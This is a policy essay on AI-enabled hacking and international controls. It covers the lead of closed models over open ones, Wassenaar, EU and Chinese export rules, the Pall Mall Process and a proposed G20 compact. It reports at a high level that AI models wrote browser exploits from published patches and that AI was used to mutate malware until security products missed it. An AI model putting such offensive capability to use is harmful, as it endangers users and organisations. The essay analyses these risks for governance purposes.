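If open models always catch up with closed ones, controls on closed models can only delay attackers. AISI calls this delay a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic made the same argument for Project Glasswing. If a company repairs a flaw during this period, attackers can't use it when they get better models later.

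But the lead is shorter than the gap between closed and open models suggests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that on April 30 AISI published its results for a second developer's model, which scored 71.4% on expert hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, and completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. That model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had safeguards but was on general sale. By late September, about five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself.

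Release dates also don't show how long an attacker waits. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the time from a closed model to an equal open one, the time a skilled attacker needs to get a good enough substitute by any route, and the time before defenders can legally use one. It concludes that the evidence doesn't settle how long the last two are. A state with stolen access keys might wait only days, while a hospital in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve might wait until the open model is released, when attackers have it too.

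The most direct test of the argument is an experiment on Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla publishes repairs to Firefox's code before it sends them out in an update. GLM-5.3 read the published repairs, worked out which flaws they fixed and wrote exploits for six recent versions of the browser. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. The computing power cost about $1,000.

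A better model helps defenders produce more repairs, but attackers can study each published repair to learn where to look for flaws, which weakens the case for giving defenders a head start. Google found attackers running agents that did much the same thing in November. Defenders gain from a head start only if users install the repairs before attackers can study them.

How often that happens depends on the product. Mozilla can ship its fixes sooner or hide the sensitive ones until the update is ready, and most of Firefox's roughly 200 million users will then get them automatically. A lead of four or five months is enough for that. It helps much less for a town council whose router needs a technician to update it by hand, or a factory with machines whose maker has gone out of business. State hackers have broken into such devices for years, and an open model makes it easier to find the ones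 that nobody has repaired. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations, including the many that have never had access to the restricted models.

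## Can governments agree on common rules for AI hacking capability?

American companies run the strongest hosted models and Chinese companies publish the strongest open ones, so neither government can control the supply alone. A useful agreement would need both of them, and ideally Israel and the European countries where spyware companies are based. So far, governments have coordinated export control lists for hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement and, more recently, made voluntary promises, such as those in the Pall Mall Process that Britain and France started in 2024.

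### Why Wassenaar is hard to use again

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and makes every decision by consensus, so any member can block a new control. Its members include Russia but not China. It replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and the talks produced Wassenaar in December 1995.

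Under the consensus rule, every member, including Russia, accepted the 2013 controls on intrusion software. But since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several additions to the lists. It has also held up new members, including Montenegro, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members can't expel Russia because its removal would also require its vote. According to an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024), Russia values its seat partly because it can veto proposals that might harm its interests.

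Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agree on small matters. In 2025 they revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The chair did not mention intrusion software or AI.

Wassenaar would be slow even without Russia's veto. Its plenary decides on proposals once a year, in December, so one made in January waits eleven months. Based on AISI's estimates, an open model would probably have caught up by then with the closed model that prompted the proposal. Each member must then change its own law. After the 2013 plenary, that took the EU a year and the United States more than eight.

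### How groups of states have acted without Russia

Some members have adopted the blocked controls on their own. In 2023 and 2024 Britain, Canada, France and Spain each added quantum computers to their national control lists, in closely matching wording. The United States followed in September 2024 and waived its licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls, which gave others a reason to adopt similar controls.

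The EU took longer because most of its common list comes from international agreements. Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that in May 2024 EU ministers promised to work on bringing controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia" into EU law. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips and other items to the list. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025), this was the first time since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

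The Commission could do this because the other Wassenaar members had already discussed these items. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the Commission says it has no authority to set EU-wide controls independently of international groups like Wassenaar, except on cyber-surveillance items. More than half of the member states have added national controls, which a buyer can sometimes avoid by routing an export through another EU country.

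*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a growing number of states acting in this way. They could write a shared entry for AI hacking agents and adopt it within months. But the method has worked for quantum computers and chipmaking machines because a few countries make nearly all of them. A coalition without China could limit Western vendors of hacking agents, but not the open models from Chinese companies that anyone can use instead.

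### The EU rule on cyber-surveillance

The EU's power over cyber-surveillance comes from its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" (people, not companies) by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

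Spyware and phone interception systems are on the EU's control list, so exporting them requires a licence. Article 5 of the regulation covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence for these if its national authority warns that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

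An AI agent that breaks into phones and copies messages would probably count as a cyber-surveillance item, but Article 5 would add little because software that gets past a phone's defences probably falls under the intrusion software entry too. The article matters more for products that don't break into anything. If a European company built a platform like S2T's, which sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by their loyalty to the government, the company might not need a licence under the list but could need one under Article 5.

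The rule would not cover an agent designed to get through company networks and steal documents, because it is not designed to watch people. The purpose test also leaves out espionage against other countries. If a European vendor had sold GTG-20006 the software it used to steal a drone maker's development kit, Article 5 would not have applied, although the list entry for intrusion software might have. General-purpose models fall outside the rule because nobody specially designed them for covert surveillance, which is the reason the Swedish authority gave about phone-unlocking devices.

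Hosted agents are another difficulty. EU law treats making software available electronically to someone outside the Union as an export. But a customer who only sends requests to a hosted agent never obtains the software, and the regulation does not specify whether use alone counts as an export.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), divides the AI entries into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

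Two of the entries deal directly with hacking. China would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, which is close to what GTG-20006 built to rewrite its malware until no security product detected it. Exporting technology for finding software flaws with AI would require a licence. The distinction is sensible because defenders also look for flaws but have little use for malware that keeps changing.

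China would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that most of the 40 entries have specific technical thresholds and that the ministries would remove technologies as they became outdated, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). One solar entry applies to production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year. That figure could stay meaningful for a decade, but a threshold for what an AI model can do may be out of date within months.

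The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the spokesperson's explanation that other cases depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. If a Chinese company installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, it needs a licence. If it puts the model on its own cloud servers abroad, it can get one almost automatically. It needs no licence when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in its June order on Claude.

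A company that publishes a restricted model for the first time would also get a licence almost automatically. This rule could not sensibly apply to technology on the banned list, so a laboratory that trained a model specifically to write malware probably could not publish it. But a general model that happens to write good exploits, like GLM-5.3, could probably still be published.

One part of the announcement, which took effect immediately, requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. It also covers exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control along with it, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must tell the Chinese government the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, but registering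 does not give it permission to export.

The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty continues and the licence requirements are still proposals. The proposals may become stricter. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (cited in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

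The current draft would barely affect foreign state hackers who use Chinese models. A Russian unit could still send requests to DeepSeek's servers or download Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the draft would make it illegal for a Chinese contractor to sell a foreign police force a system for generating malware, and China has had no comparable rule on AI.

American, Chinese and European rules are more alike than the governments' rhetoric suggests. The table compares how they treat four ways a foreign customer might get AI hacking capability.

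| What the foreign customer gets | United States | China, under the draft | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | Not an export on BIS's traditional view | Not an export | Unsettled |
| Published weights | No licence | No licence once public | No licence |
| A private copy of a closed general-purpose model | Probably no licence, unless BIS demands one | Licence if the model is on the restricted list | Probably no licence |
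| A purpose-built attack agent | Licence for many government buyers | Ban on generating malware, licence for finding flaws | Licence if it counts as intrusion software |

China, the United States and Europe don't restrict published model weights. Chinese companies win foreign users by publishing models, and American and European governments don't want to require licenses for scientific papers and open-source software. An agreement that followed existing law would therefore mainly cover purpose-built hacking agents, which a capable state can build for itself.

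### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with the trade in commercial hacking tools and services. Governments, technology companies and campaign groups take part. At a second conference, held in Paris in April 2025, states adopted a voluntary code of practice based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency.

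States that support the code agree to use hacking tools lawfully and against specific targets, and to put their agencies under independent oversight. The code also encourages them to control exports, check a vendor's conduct before buying from it, and help victims. These states accept that police and intelligence services may have good reasons to hack, so the code regulates the market without trying to close it.

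Twenty-one states backed the code at first, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ghana. Later that month, the US State Department said the United States would join. Israel, home of NSO and Candiru, did not sign, and neither did China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates. Greece, Italy and Poland signed, and all three had seen spyware found on the phones of journalists or politicians.

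Those three signatures give victims and opposition parties a public promise to quote, but there is no penalty for breaking it. In August 2025, four months after the State Department's announcement, US immigration officials revived their contract with Paragon despite the abuses in Italy.

A company that sells AI hacking agents to police forces would fall within the Process's scope, because the agents are commercial intrusion tools. A government that combines a free framework with an open-weight model buys nothing, so the parts of the code about vendors don't apply, but those about government behaviour still do. The standard of precision would be hard to meet with a system that can attack thirty organisations at once.

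### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, prime minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be a force for good and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

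Hacking falls under only the fourth aim, and Burnham did not say who counts as a bad actor. Burnham worries mainly about AI that improves itself without human control, but the second and third aims would also help against hackers. If every developer had to report serious misuse, governments would hear of a state operation on a Chinese or American model without relying on the company's goodwill. Before release, outside testers would also find models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's tests.

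The G20 is a better place than Wassenaar to look for such a deal in one respect, because China, India and the United States all belong. Like Wassenaar, however, it works by consensus and includes Russia. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that in September 2026 all its members, including China and Russia, backed a non-binding American framework for light regulation of AI. It calls for governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and work closely with industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the June order against Anthropic, announced the accord.

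Britain is therefore asking for more from governments that agreed three months earlier to do little. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged officials at the September meeting to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. AI-assisted hacking more clearly counts as actual harm than the loss of human control does, so Britain might find it easier to get agreement on reporting misuse than on its main theme.

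Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham's plan needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements inside the British government as obstacles. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together over financial regulation after the 2008 crash. The G20 governments were all losing money from the same crisis, but several of the governments Burnham needs run hacking operations against each other.

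### Governments as customers

The governments that would write common rules also want the tools, and they generally write exceptions for themselves. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The US executive order on commercial spyware lets each agency decide whether a product is too risky for it to use. Export controls restrict sales to foreigners but leave the home government free to buy the same product.

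In justifying the draft, the Chinese ministry's spokesperson warned of the harm that AI malware tools could do if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got them, but did not mention hacking by states. China's contractors could go on supplying Chinese security agencies, as i-Soon allegedly did. Beijing's worry about models like Anthropic's Mythos has led it to seek its own, and Chinese companies are trying to build them, according to AsiaOne.

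Western governments have similar mixed motives. Britain's NCSC, which publishes warnings about AI-assisted attacks, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign networks. When Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations in June, it included US government agencies but not Anthropic's foreign partners.

Officials can reasonably reply that police hacking a kidnapper's phone with a judge's permission are not doing what GTG-20006 did, and that a government that gave up these tools could not verify that its rivals had done the same. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but an AI hacking agent is a set of files that fits in a small server room and leaves no trace until someone uses it.

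States have had slightly more success with promises about whom they attack. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies over the next year, though the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It depended on being able to tell who was behind an intrusion, which AI is making harder.

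The most practical step the two countries have taken so far is a smaller one. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. They had already agreed to keep humans in charge of decisions on nuclear weapons. Other governments are also interested in sharing incident reports, which was among the main subjects outside child safety at talks France hosted that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Neither side has to give up a tool to use such a channel. It could help when an AI agent attacks a power company without orders from either government, or when a criminal gang in one country uses the other's model. It would be of little use against an operation run by one of the two governments, which would have every reason to deny it.
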